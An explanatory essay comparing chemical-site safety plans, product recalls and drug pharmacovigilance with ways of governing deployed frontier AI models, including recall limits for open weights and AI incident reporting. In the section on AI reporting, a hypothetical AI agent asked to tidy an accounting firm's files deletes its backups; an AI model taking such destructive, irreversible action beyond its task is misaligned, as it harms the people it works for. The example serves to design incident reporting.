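# Product recall and post-market surveillance as precedents for deployed AI models

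## How law handles hazards at a site and hazards in products already sold

A product recall is a measure to return, disable or repair products that users already have. Post-market surveillance is the organised collection and analysis of evidence about a product's hazards after it goes on sale. Governments rely on both for medicines, cars, aircraft and household goods because testing before sale never catches every danger, and people already have the product when the remaining dangers are discovered.

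The law usually controls hazards at a fixed site, such as a chemical plant or a fuel depot, through a safety plan. The company that runs the site writes the plan, and a public authority checks it.

The law could treat frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, either as hazards at a site or as products already sold. So far their developers have mostly written plans. But they release the models to users worldwide, sometimes as files that anyone can copy, which looks much more like selling a product than running a hazardous site.

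### The plan for a site

The European Union's law on major chemical accidents is nicknamed after Seveso, the Italian town where a plant released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. The current version, Seveso III, is *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012). Britain applies nearly all of it through the COMAH regulations. *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*, a guidance page from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains what a company has to do.

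The operator first adds up the dangerous substances on its site. An annex to the law gives two threshold quantities for each substance or category. A site above the first threshold is "lower-tier", and a site above the second is "upper-tier", which carries heavier duties.

Operators in both tiers notify the authority of the site's address, the person in charge, the substances present and the surroundings. They also write a major-accident prevention policy, usually a short document on aims and responsibilities. Upper-tier operators must also write a much longer safety report. It describes the site, including its weather and geology, and lists the substances, the possible accidents, their causes, and either their probability or the conditions in which they could happen. It also covers equipment that would limit the damage, such as filters and fire-fighting systems, and neighbouring sites where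 an accident might trigger another. Upper-tier operators also write an internal emergency plan, which must cover even unlikely disasters, such as several tank fires after an explosion.

In England, HSE and the Environment Agency are the main readers of this material; for nuclear sites, the Office for Nuclear Regulation replaces HSE. Their assessors follow a manual included in HSE's *Competent Authority procedures and delivery guides* and tell the operator their conclusions. The local authority uses the operator's information to write a second emergency plan for the area outside the site. People who live nearby receive safety instructions without having to ask. Inspectors normally visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least once every three years. The operator reviews the safety report at least every five years, and sooner after a major accident or when new facts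 justify it. Under Seveso III, the operator must be able to show at any time that it has taken all necessary measures. If those measures are "seriously deficient", the authorities must prohibit the site's use.

All of these duties apply to a particular site. Seveso III covers an "establishment", defined as "the whole location under the control of an operator" where dangerous substances are present. It does not cover transport by road, rail, sea or air outside such places. According to an HSE note on pipelines, the British regulations also exclude transport, except at a site that already qualifies for other reasons. A tanker of chlorine can therefore count towards the plan while it is parked in the yard, but other rules apply once it is on the motorway.

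The law's definition of a major accident includes danger outside the site, so it provides for external emergency plans and for safety distances between plants and housing. The source of the danger, however, has to stay on the site. As long as it does, one company can inspect it, alter it and shut it down, and an order to close the plant applies to every tank that the plan covers.

These rules seem to have worked fairly well, though their effect is hard to measure and both assessments cited here come from the institutions that made the law. In the preamble to Seveso III, the European Union credited the previous directive with making accidents less likely and less severe, and noted that the rate of major accidents had stayed stable. The European Commission's *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025) found that installations across Europe now operate more safely.

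### Frontier safety frameworks as site plans

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's own written rules for testing and safeguarding its most capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of them. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, at which the company must add protections. Eleven cover the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and change the model. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use, and eight give conditions for halting development.

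In California such a framework is now a legal duty for the largest companies. The state's law, Senate Bill 53 or SB 53, defines a frontier model by the computing power that went into its training, more than 10^26 operations. As Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, explains, some of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. The core of the Californian duty is in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, and it lines up with Seveso III fairly well:

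| | Chemical site under Seveso III | Large AI developer under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What brings the rules into play | Quantity of dangerous substances on site | Computing power used in training, and revenue |
| Main documents | Prevention policy; safety report for upper-tier sites | Frontier AI framework; transparency report for each new model |
| Who sets the danger thresholds | Legislators, in an annex | The developer, in its framework |
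| Regular review | Every five years at least | Every year at least |
| Who reads them | An authority that must examine the safety report | The public; a state emergency office gets summaries of risks from internal use |

The largest difference is that an AI developer decides which abilities count as dangerous and how to measure them, whereas a chemical company cannot decide for itself what counts as a large quantity of chlorine. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends letting AI companies decide because they have much of the technical expertise and AI changes too fast for fixed rules. It describes SB 53 as a law under which companies design their own risk management and government bodies check their claims about it.

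The capability thresholds also measure what a model can do rather than how likely anyone is to come to harm. Older safety-critical industries set limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable.

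Developers have also borrowed more directly from the older industries. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer in their frameworks to "safety cases", which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that safety cases for AI alignment keep the name and basic idea but differ significantly from established practice.

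The nearest thing to a fence in these frameworks is the security around the model's weights. Section 22757.12 requires developers to describe how they protect "unreleased model weights" from theft and tampering. This protection works much like a fence for a model that never leaves the company, but most models do leave. For those models, the frameworks include safeguards for users, and many provide for further tests after release. Their last resorts, however, mostly concern what the company still holds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some frameworks include deleting a model's weights, while others only pause development. Neither measure would affect a copy on someone else's computer.

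### The product regime as a loop

Product law covers hazards that a site plan doesn't, in products that other people already have. The details vary a lot between drugs and cars, but dealing with such a hazard takes six basic steps. Suppose a company has sold 100,000 kettles, and some have bases that overheat.

1. Detect. Owners complain, shops take kettles back, a hospital treats a burn. Each report means little alone, so somebody has to collect them in one place. A pattern in the reports is a signal, a hint that the product may cause a harm, which nobody has yet confirmed.
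2. Assess. Engineers take the returned kettles apart. They try to find out whether the base or the owner's wiring caused the fire, how bad the harm could get, and which other kettles contain the same part.
3. Decide. The maker or a regulator makes a defect determination, the formal finding that a product is unsafe, which triggers legal duties. A company has an obvious reason to put this off, because everything after it costs money.
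4. Notify. The company tells the regulator, the shops and the owners. It may have no idea who the owners are.
5. Remedy. The company repairs the kettles, replaces them or takes them back for a refund.
6. Verify. Somebody counts. The completion rate is the share of recalled units that owners or the company have actually repaired, returned or disabled. If it is low, the company has to go back and notify people again, and if the repaired kettles overheat as well, the whole process starts over.

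Seveso III includes some elements of post-market surveillance. After a major accident, the operator must report what happened and how it will prevent a repeat, and governments pass the lessons on to the European Commission. But because the plant's location is already known, the law has no step for tracing units and no completion rate.

The remedies differ in how far they reach. A withdrawal stops further supply of a product but doesn't retrieve units already sold. If a supermarket clears a contaminated brand of peanut butter from its shelves, the jars in people's cupboards stay there and remain dangerous. A recall also seeks the return of products that customers already have, as when a manufacturer asks parents to return a cot with a weak side rail for a refund. A field correction repairs or changes a product where it is. For example, a technician might replace the faulty door lock on a washing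 machine at the owner's home. The terms overlap, since a company can carry out a recall through field corrections, and EU law has its own definitions of withdrawal and recall.

A warning on its own is the weakest response. Ziosi and colleagues describe a ranking in international safety standards that puts safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for the user last, because people may not follow it. The ranking is for designers, but it applies equally to warnings about products already sold, since an owner may read a notice about a kettle and keep using it.

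### How a model reaches its users

For an AI model, the choice of remedy depends on where the weights are and who controls the machine that runs them.

Many people use hosted models over a network, while the weights stay on servers controlled by the provider (the company that develops the model and makes it available) or its cloud partners. A provider that runs the servers itself has almost complete control. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that a provider can monitor this kind of access, limit it, and block a user at any time. The provider can also change the model without notice. A kettle maker has no comparable way to repair all the kettles it has sold. The provider's control is a nuisance for deployers, the companies and people who use a model in a product or service, because the model they rely on may change or vanish.

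A cloud company may run a provider's model on its own servers and sell access to its own customers. The cloud company can then stop serving the model without the provider's agreement. The provider may be able to change or stop the model alone, depending on the contract and how the two have set up the service, but a shutdown may need both to act.

A third route puts the model on machines that the customer controls, either its own hardware or rented cloud servers. The provider can offer a corrected version, but the customer has to install it. Only the customer can switch off the old version, unless a cloud company hosts it and closes the account. Solaiman and colleagues count version stability and the lack of outside dependencies as advantages of local hosting, but these same features make a recall difficult.

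Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The provider can remove its download page, and platforms such as Hugging Face, which host models from many developers, can remove theirs. This amounts to a withdrawal, which makes new copies harder to get but does not affect existing ones. Each holder can still keep, alter or delete their copy. Cost limits who can run the largest models, but it is a weak barrier overall. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight specialised chips, costing about $200,000 in total. They also noted that small versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 could run on a personal computer.

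Those small versions are derivative models, made by further training, merging or imitating another model. Whoever holds a derivative can change it or switch it off, but the original provider usually can't and may not know it exists. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's own service, however, the result normally stays on the provider's servers, where the provider can still control it. A derivative may also lack the original's safeguards, since further training can override them even unintentionally. It is unclear who would be the "maker" in a recall. Ziosi and colleagues observe that reuse blurs the line between users and producers of AI, and that there is no standard method for listing which systems depend on which model.

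One model can spread by several of these routes at once. A recall order could then work completely on the provider's servers but have almost no effect on copies on private machines. Governments have begun to use such powers anyway. The European Union has been able to order the recall of a model since August 2026, and in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to shut down two of its models. Do the rules for drugs, cars, aircraft and kettles fit frontier AI better than a safety plan for a site, and what can a recall achieve when nobody can get the copies back?

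## How drug regulators detect harms that trials missed

A new medicine is tested much more strictly before sale than a kettle, but regulators still expect it to cause some harms that nobody has seen yet. They look for these through pharmacovigilance, the post-market surveillance of medicines. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration Adverse Event Monitoring System* (2026) gives the usual reasons trials miss harms: they are too small, they end too soon, and their patients are less varied than the people who later take the drug.

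### What a trial can rule out

Suppose 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none of them has liver failure. The drug might still cause it. If the true risk is p, each patient escapes with probability 1 − p, and all n patients escape with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest risk that still fits the result, statisticians usually look for the p at which a trial with no cases would have only a 5% chance of happening:

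(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small risks, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the "rule of three". With 3,000 patients the upper bound is 1 in 1,000, so if a million people then took the drug, as many as 1,000 could have liver failure without contradicting the trial.

A harm that affects 1 in 10,000 users has a 74% chance of not appearing among 3,000 trial patients. To bring the upper bound on the rate of an unobserved harm down to 1 in 100,000, a company would have to test the drug on 300,000 people, far more than it could normally recruit.

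Companies also use the rule when they list side effects on a label. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance is that they should use 3/n for a harm found only after the drug went on sale, rather than estimate its frequency from the number of reports. This can make a rare harm look common. If only 300 people took part in the trials, the formula gives 1 in 100, even if the real frequency is closer to 1 in a million.

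The rule of three only works for harms that never occurred in the trial. Heart attacks are harder to attribute to a drug because some patients will have one anyway. If a drug doubles a risk of 1 in 200, it adds five heart attacks per thousand patients, and a small trial can easily miss that increase.

### One report on its way to the regulator

Suppose a woman's liver fails after three weeks on a new painkiller, and her doctor suspects the drug. Doctors in the United States report such cases voluntarily, either to the manufacturer or directly to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard* calls reports made directly to the FDA "direct reports" and separates them from the ones that manufacturers send in. Regulators call this system spontaneous reporting because it depends on somebody noticing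 a problem and deciding to report it.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires a drug company to review everything it hears, from any country, about harm from its drug. The company must decide whether each event is serious and whether it is unexpected. Serious events include death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects, as well as events that, in medical judgment, could lead to one of these without treatment. An event is unexpected if the current label doesn't list it. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes, because it is much more severe.

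The woman's case is serious and unexpected, so the company must send the FDA an "Alert report" within 15 calendar days of first hearing about it. If the doctor instead told a distributor whose name is on the label, the distributor could pass the case to the company within five days rather than report it itself. The company must then investigate, send any new information within another 15 days, and keep a record of its attempts if it can't find out more. Events that are not both serious and unexpected go into periodic reports, which are due every three months for the first three years after approval and once a year after that.

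The report identifies the woman by a code instead of her name. It gives her age, sex and weight, the dose and dates, her other medicines and illnesses, and the lot number of the tablets. It also records whether she got better after she stopped taking the drug and whether the problem came back if she took it again, which is the closest a single case can come to an experiment.

The company must report adverse events "whether or not considered drug related", and it may deny that a report is an admission that the drug caused the harm. This seems sensible, since a company that had to admit fault before reporting would wait as long as it could. If a company fails to keep records or make reports, the FDA may withdraw the drug's approval.

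In the European Union, companies report suspected drug reactions to a shared database called EudraVigilance. They must report serious ones within 15 days, wherever in the world they occur and whether or not the label lists them, and non-serious ones that occur inside the EU within 90 days. Both deadlines run from when the company learns of the reaction, as in the incident-reporting rules for AI.

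For years, the American reports went into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System. In March 2026, the FDA launched a replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which also covers vaccines, cosmetics and other products. The agency had been handling about 6 million reports a year in seven databases. It now publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. According to the FDA, each event gets a term from a standard medical dictionary so that a computer can count similar cases even if doctors describe them differently.

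### Finding a signal in the reports

Nobody can read 6 million reports a year and remember which drugs keep coming up. Computers look for combinations of drug and event that turn up more often than they should. The usual method, called disproportionality analysis, sorts all the reports in a database into four groups. Here is an invented example with 100,000 reports:

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other events |
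|---|---|---|
| The new painkiller | a = 20 | b = 980 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 98,800 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the share of liver failure among the painkiller's reports with its share among the reports for all other drugs:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Liver failure makes up 20 of the painkiller's 1,000 reports, or 2%. For the other drugs it makes up 200 of 99,000, or about 0.2%. The PRR is therefore about 9.9. If the painkiller were like the other drugs, it would have about two reports of liver failure instead of 20.

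The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds in place of shares:

ROR = ad / bc

Here it is (20 × 98,800) / (980 × 200), or about 10.1. The two measures are close as long as the event makes up a small share of all reports.

A high ratio may be a coincidence if it rests on one or two cases, so analysts also set minimum standards. *Safety Evaluation of the Combination with Dexrazoxane and Anthracyclines*, a study of cancer drugs, lists a rule named after Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA. The rule requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce, and chance alone would produce a value of 4 or more slightly less than 1 time in 20. For the ROR, the usual test is at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. The painkiller easily passes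 both tests, with a chi-squared value of about 146 and an ROR interval from about 6.3 to 16.

These cut-offs are conventions. *Cardiovascular Safety Landscape of ADT in Prostate Cancer Treatment* states that no universally accepted standard exists. *Comparative analysis of adverse drug reaction reports for leukotriene receptor antagonists*, a study of asthma and allergy drugs, required both the ROR and the PRR to be above 2. Stricter cut-offs give reviewers fewer false alarms to check but miss more real harms.

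A PRR of 10 doesn't mean that the painkiller makes liver failure ten times as likely, or even that it causes liver failure. The table doesn't include the number of users, so the PRR would be the same whether those 20 reports came from 2,000 patients or 2 million.

The ratios also depend on what people decide to report. If a news programme about the painkiller prompts doctors to report 40 cases of liver failure that they would otherwise have left unreported, the PRR rises from 9.9 to about 28.6, even though liver failure has not become more common. Publicity can also hide a signal. If the programme is about nausea and prompts 1,000 extra nausea reports, liver failure makes up a smaller share of the painkiller's reports and its PRR falls to about 5.

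The link may also be due to confounding, which means that something else explains it. Perhaps doctors give this painkiller mainly to heavy drinkers because the alternatives upset their stomachs. Heavy drinkers would have liver failure more often than other patients whichever drug they took.

Reviewers use a signal only to decide where to look. They read the individual cases, check for duplicates and other causes, and compare the reports with trials and other data, as *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Essentials* (2025) describes. The FDA also posts potential signals on its website.

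### The harms that nobody reports

Most harmful drug reactions are never reported to the database. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many the reporting system had received. In the median study, 94% of the reactions were missing, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

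Doctors often fail to report even serious drug reactions. In general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% overall and 80% for more serious ones, but in hospitals it was 95% for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Canada had 674 cases over six years, and its reporting system received 4% of them.

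At the median rate, 50 actual cases would produce three reports, which is only just enough for a signal under the MHRA rule.

Reporting is very uneven, and differences between drugs and events can be large enough to create a false signal or hide a real one. If doctors failed to report 94% of cases for every drug and event, the formulas would still work fairly well, because all four numbers in the table would shrink by the same proportion and the PRR would stay the same. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) compared FAERS reports with the number of cases expected from each drug's known side effects and estimated use. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the share of expected cases reported ranged from about 0.01% to 44%, depending on the drug and the event. Some other drugs had more reports than expected cases, which suggests that the estimates are quite rough.

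Reporting also varies between patients. The FDA has highlighted a study suggesting that people in rural and low-income counties, and people with limited English, may be less likely to report, partly because they don't know the system exists. Harms that mainly affect these groups could go unnoticed for longer.

### Vioxx

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, caused a kind of harm that is hard to detect through spontaneous reporting. It went on sale in the United States in 1999, mostly for arthritis. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding, and rofecoxib was easier on the stomach.

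Merck's VIGOR trial was meant to confirm that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach than naproxen. *Comparison of upper gastrointestinal toxicity of rofecoxib and naproxen* (2000) reports that the trial randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to one of the two drugs. The rofecoxib group took 50 mg a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use. The trial also recorded 20 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group and four in the naproxen group, over roughly the same number of patient-years.

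The published article left out three of the 20 heart attacks. The journal's editors explained this five years later in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), after lawyers had obtained an internal memo. They wrote that at least two of the article's authors had known about the three heart attacks more than four months before publication. The authors replied that these came after the trial's cut-off date for such events. All three were in patients who did not need aspirin to protect their hearts, so the omission made the drug look safer for that group. But the overall ratio was 4.25 without them and 5 with them, so even the incomplete figures gave a strong warning.

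VIGOR had no placebo group, so the ratio could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. The article presented the result as a benefit of naproxen. Naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks to account for the whole difference. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) combined the observational studies and found a reduction of about 14%, far too little to explain VIGOR's result.

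Researchers gave public warnings early on. Mukherjee and two colleagues (2001) reviewed VIGOR and other trials and reported that rofecoxib patients had 2.38 times the naproxen group's risk of a wider set of events, including strokes and unstable angina. But pooled data from other trials seemed reassuring because they had shown no significant difference between rofecoxib and either a placebo or painkillers other than naproxen. Observational studies disagreed with one another, and rofecoxib stayed on the market.

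The APPROVe trial, which ended the argument over rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk, was designed to test whether the drug could prevent bowel polyps from coming back. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported the cardiovascular results in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*. The plan was for 1,287 patients to take 25 mg of rofecoxib a day and 1,299 to take a placebo for three years. By the end, 46 patients on rofecoxib had had a confirmed heart attack, stroke or other event involving a blood clot, compared with 26 on placebo. Adjusted for time in the trial, the risk was 1.92 times as high on rofecoxib (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). The trial stopped on 30 September 2004, about two months early, on the advice of its safety board and steering committee. Merck took the drug off the market worldwide the same day.

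Topol (2004), a cardiologist who had co-written the 2001 warning, complained in *Failing the Public Health* that the danger came to light "only by happenstance". This is slightly unfair to the trial, because Bresalier and colleagues, some of whom worked for Merck, had planned in advance to monitor heart problems. But even after VIGOR, nobody had run a large placebo-controlled trial mainly to study the drug's effects on the heart.

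*Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the final analysis, found that the relative risk had not changed much over time and that the data were compatible with an early increase. Bresalier and colleagues had first reported that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months, which suggested that taking the drug for a few weeks did not raise the risk. The final analysis included follow-up after patients stopped treatment and used a slightly different set of events.

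Americans filled about 107 million prescriptions for rofecoxib. Applying the relative risks from the VIGOR and APPROVe trials to that number gives between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, many of them fatal. These are rough figures. They assume that ordinary patients faced the same relative risks as trial patients, and APPROVe recorded ten deaths in each group. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* combined the randomised trials in chronological order to estimate when the evidence became good enough to act on. It found that by the end of 2000 the risk of a heart attack on rofecoxib was already 2.3 times as high as on the alternatives (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33), and concluded that the drug should have been withdrawn several years earlier than it was.

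Reports from doctors didn't settle the matter because doctors notice rare and strange reactions much more easily than heart attacks, which are common among older people, including many arthritis patients. In the APPROVe trial, rofecoxib caused about one extra cardiovascular event for every 140 people who took it for a year. A doctor with 30 patients on the drug might see one heart attack in a few years and would have no particular reason to blame a painkiller.

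### Searching medical records

Active surveillance means searching medical records for signs of harm, for example by comparing heart attacks among people on different painkillers, without waiting for a doctor to become suspicious. It detected the harm from rofecoxib, but too late to matter. In a Californian health plan's records for 1999 to 2001, the odds of serious heart disease were about 1.6 times as high for patients on rofecoxib as for those on celecoxib, a similar painkiller.

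In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to build a system for detecting drug harms that trials missed, with data on 100 million patients. The system, called Sentinel, relies mostly on insurance claims, which show what drugs people collected and what treatment they had. The data come from several sources in a common format, so the same analysis can run on all of them. By October 2025, according to the Sentinel Initiative (2025), the system covered 138.7 million people whose records were still being updated.

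Sentinel provides a count of users, which spontaneous reports lack. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) gives an example. The FDA came across a published case of a baby whose blood sugar had dropped dangerously during treatment with nadolol, a beta-blocker, for a birthmark-like growth. It used Sentinel to find how many children took beta-blockers, what they took them for, and how often their blood sugar fell. It then approved a new warning on the labels of these drugs. In another case, it looked at serious infections among patients taking ustekinumab for Crohn's disease and decided it didn't need to act.

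In both cases, somebody already suspected a harm. Since 2022 the FDA has also used Sentinel to search for harms that nobody has suspected. By the end of 2024, two alerts from these searches had led to a closer look, and the FDA dropped both. So for now the FDA mainly uses Sentinel to check signals, and it still needs doctors to notice possible harms.

Insurance claims are also incomplete. They show that a patient went to hospital, but often not the test results or how ill the patient was, and they generally leave out drugs bought without a prescription, such as aspirin. The FDA has started to link claims to electronic health records to fill some of these gaps.

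The same 2007 law lets the FDA require a company to run a study when reports and Sentinel aren't enough to assess a serious risk, or a clinical trial if a study wouldn't be enough. This power would have been useful after VIGOR, but it isn't clear how much faster the system has become overall. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026) compared drugs from before and after the law and found no difference in the time to the FDA's first safety action. Among drugs that had an action within five years of approval, however, the action came sooner under the new law.

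### What a regulator can do about a harmful drug

Once the FDA concludes that a drug is causing harm, it usually changes the label and leaves the drug on sale, as it did for beta-blockers. It might add a side effect, an instruction for doctors to check for a particular illness first, or a boxed warning at the top. The FDA has counted 12 label changes and one product withdrawal among the results of 784 Sentinel analyses since 2016.

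Busy doctors may not read label changes, or any other warning. For a few drugs, the FDA therefore requires the company to run a safety programme called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). Some of these programmes allow a pharmacy to dispense the drug only if the doctor or patient has met certain conditions.

Clozapine treats schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, but it can destroy the white blood cells that fight infection. From 2015, a safety programme shared by all its makers, called a REMS, required regular blood counts and a record of the results. The Sentinel Operations Center describes how the FDA later used medical records to see whether patients were having the tests and what happened to those whose counts fell. The agency presented the findings to its advisers in November 2024 and ended the programme in June 2025. Restrictions have drawbacks, since a patient who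 misses a blood test may have to go without the drug, and this one lasted about ten years before the FDA decided it was no longer worth keeping.

A suspension takes a drug off sale while the authorities decide what to do. EU regulators can suspend a medicine's authorisation, and in the United States the health secretary can suspend approval at once if a drug is an "imminent hazard". Withdrawing approval permanently normally takes longer, because the company has a right to a hearing. Companies often withdraw the drug themselves before then, as Merck did with Vioxx.

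If the fault is in one batch, such as tablets with the wrong dose, the company can recall that batch and keep selling the rest, which is one reason reports include a lot number. If the drug itself is the problem, withdrawing it from sale ends most use within a few months, as prescriptions run out. Patients may still have tablets at home and need to be told to stop taking them.

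## Reporting and detecting harms from deployed AI models

Tests of an AI model before release miss harms for some of the same reasons that drug trials do, and testers can't think of everything that people will try. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, therefore recommended a system for reporting AI "adverse events", a term from medicine.

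Suppose a small accounting firm asks an AI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself, to tidy its files. The agent deletes the firm's backups, and the owner wants to report it. An AI counterpart to pharmacovigilance would have to settle what counts as an event, which product was involved, how often people use that product, what to compare it with, how to judge the cause, and who reads the report.

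### What a useful report needs

A drug company can recognise a serious event by its outcome, such as a death or a hospital stay. When an AI agent deletes a firm's backups, the event is harder to classify, since the firm might lose an afternoon's work or go bankrupt. An employee might also stop the agent in time. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that could have caused harm as incidents too. The software industry would prefer a shorter list of incidents. BSA, a software trade group, asks regulators to concentrate on genuinely serious harms in *EU* (2025), its statement on the European rules. A shorter list would give officials fewer reports to read, but it would leave out near misses that might have warned them.

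The report also has to identify the product. A drug report gives the lot number, but the accounting firm may know only a brand name, and the provider may have recently changed the model behind it. The host matters as well. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that when Google hosts Anthropic's models, it applies its own filter for suspected child abuse images in addition to Anthropic's filters. Investigators would therefore need the exact model version, the host, the date, the deployer's instructions and the tools the agent could use. The firm can't see most of this, but the provider could look it up if the report included a session code.

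Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) concede in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that incident reports can't show the size of a risk without a count of uses. Twenty reports of deleted backups would be alarming if agents had done 10,000 comparable jobs, but much less so if they had done 100 million. Providers of hosted models have these counts but publish little of this data. In a 2024 index of openness among AI developers, cited by Bommasani and colleagues, the average score for information about models' use and effects was 15%, the lowest of any area. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) proposes linking incident reports to usage data. Someone would first have to choose a unit of use, because a session may be a single question or an agent working all night.

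A provider of a hosted model can make comparisons more easily than a drug regulator, because it can give a new version to a random half of its users and leave the others on the old one. If agents delete backups in 40 of every million jobs on the new version and 20 on the old, a few million jobs are enough to rule out chance. A drug company would have to run a large trial to learn as much. Comparing rival companies' models is harder because one company may have more programmers among its customers, and the same kind of confounding makes drug reports difficult to interpret.

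The rule of three also applies to AI models. If a provider finds no deleted backups in 3 million jobs, the true rate is probably below 1 in a million. A popular model could complete 3 million jobs much faster than a drug could reach 3 million patients. But the calculation assumes that the provider would notice every case, and an accounting firm whose backups were deleted may not find out until its computer breaks down a year later.

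A doctor who suspects that a drug is harming a patient can stop the drug and see whether the patient recovers. An engineer who suspects that an instruction led an AI model to cause harm can rerun the session a hundred times, with and without the instruction, if the provider has kept the log and the old version of the model. This is a better experiment than a doctor can usually do, but it tests only the model's behavior. If a man stops taking his heart medicine after a chatbot advises him to and then dies, a rerun can show how often the model gives that advice, but not whether he would have stopped anyway.

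Reading the reports is also expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, billions of dollars over ten years. According to Gailmard and colleagues, the US AI Safety Institute, the government's main centre of expertise on these models, had a budget of $10 million in 2024.

### Two proposals that borrow from medicine

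Gailmard and colleagues at Stanford University compared 11 reporting systems, mostly US government ones for medicine, transport and computer security. They propose requiring developers to report a short list of severe events, such as security breaches, safety-critical failures and malicious behaviour that emerges in a model. Deployers and users could voluntarily report anything else. Officials would review the list regularly, and one central office would send each report to the agency with expertise in that field, so a fault in an AI medical device would go to the FDA.

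One proposal would protect AI developers that report harms promptly and honestly from punishment, unless they were wilfully negligent. It is based on a confidential system that NASA runs for American aviation, in which pilots who report a safety problem get some immunity from penalties. Drug companies have weaker protection, since they can report a reaction while denying that their drug caused it. Developers would probably report more if they were protected, though a court would still have to decide what counts as wilful negligence.

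The Stanford design would give outside researchers access to anonymised reports. Gailmard and colleagues point to RADAR, a group of academics who found reactions to cancer treatments and blood thinners that trials and the reporting system had missed. Outsiders may be even more useful for AI because they have found some of the most serious failures so far.

The voluntary part would probably receive very few reports. Doctors leave most drug reactions unreported, even though they are trained to recognise them, and a user whose chatbot gives subtly wrong tax advice has no trained professional to spot the error. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that compliance can be low even where reporting is compulsory, as with reactions to vaccines. They also suggest exempting a developer from some compulsory reporting if it tests a model well before release and publishes a summary. This seems a mistake,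 because the main purpose of reporting is to find what the tests missed.

Ansari argues that AI regulators should copy drug surveillance. Most AI rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but a model can become more capable after training if it gets better tools, more time to reason or many copies of itself to work with. Regulators should therefore monitor "the deployed system as actually used". Ansari also concludes from medicine that a regulator can run the reporting system itself, which helps if a company is dishonest, and that the system should be good at picking out a few severe cases from many minor ones.

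The first of these points is the strongest, because an approval before release can't cover abilities that appear later. The point about dishonest companies is weaker. Even the FDA relies on manufacturers for many of its reports, though doctors can report to it directly if a company doesn't. With AI, the person who sees the problem may be a criminal who benefits from it and has little reason to report it.

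A count of injuries would also give late warning of a model's new abilities, because a model that becomes good at breaking into computers hurts nobody until somebody uses it for that. Besides medicine, Ansari looks at banks' reports of suspicious transactions and at aviation. Ansari considers aviation the most useful guide for incident reporting because it separates reporting from liability, and its investigators are independent of both the airlines and the regulator.

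### Deadlines in Europe, California and New York

Governments have already made some reporting compulsory. The main duties are:

| Rule and who it covers | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55: providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
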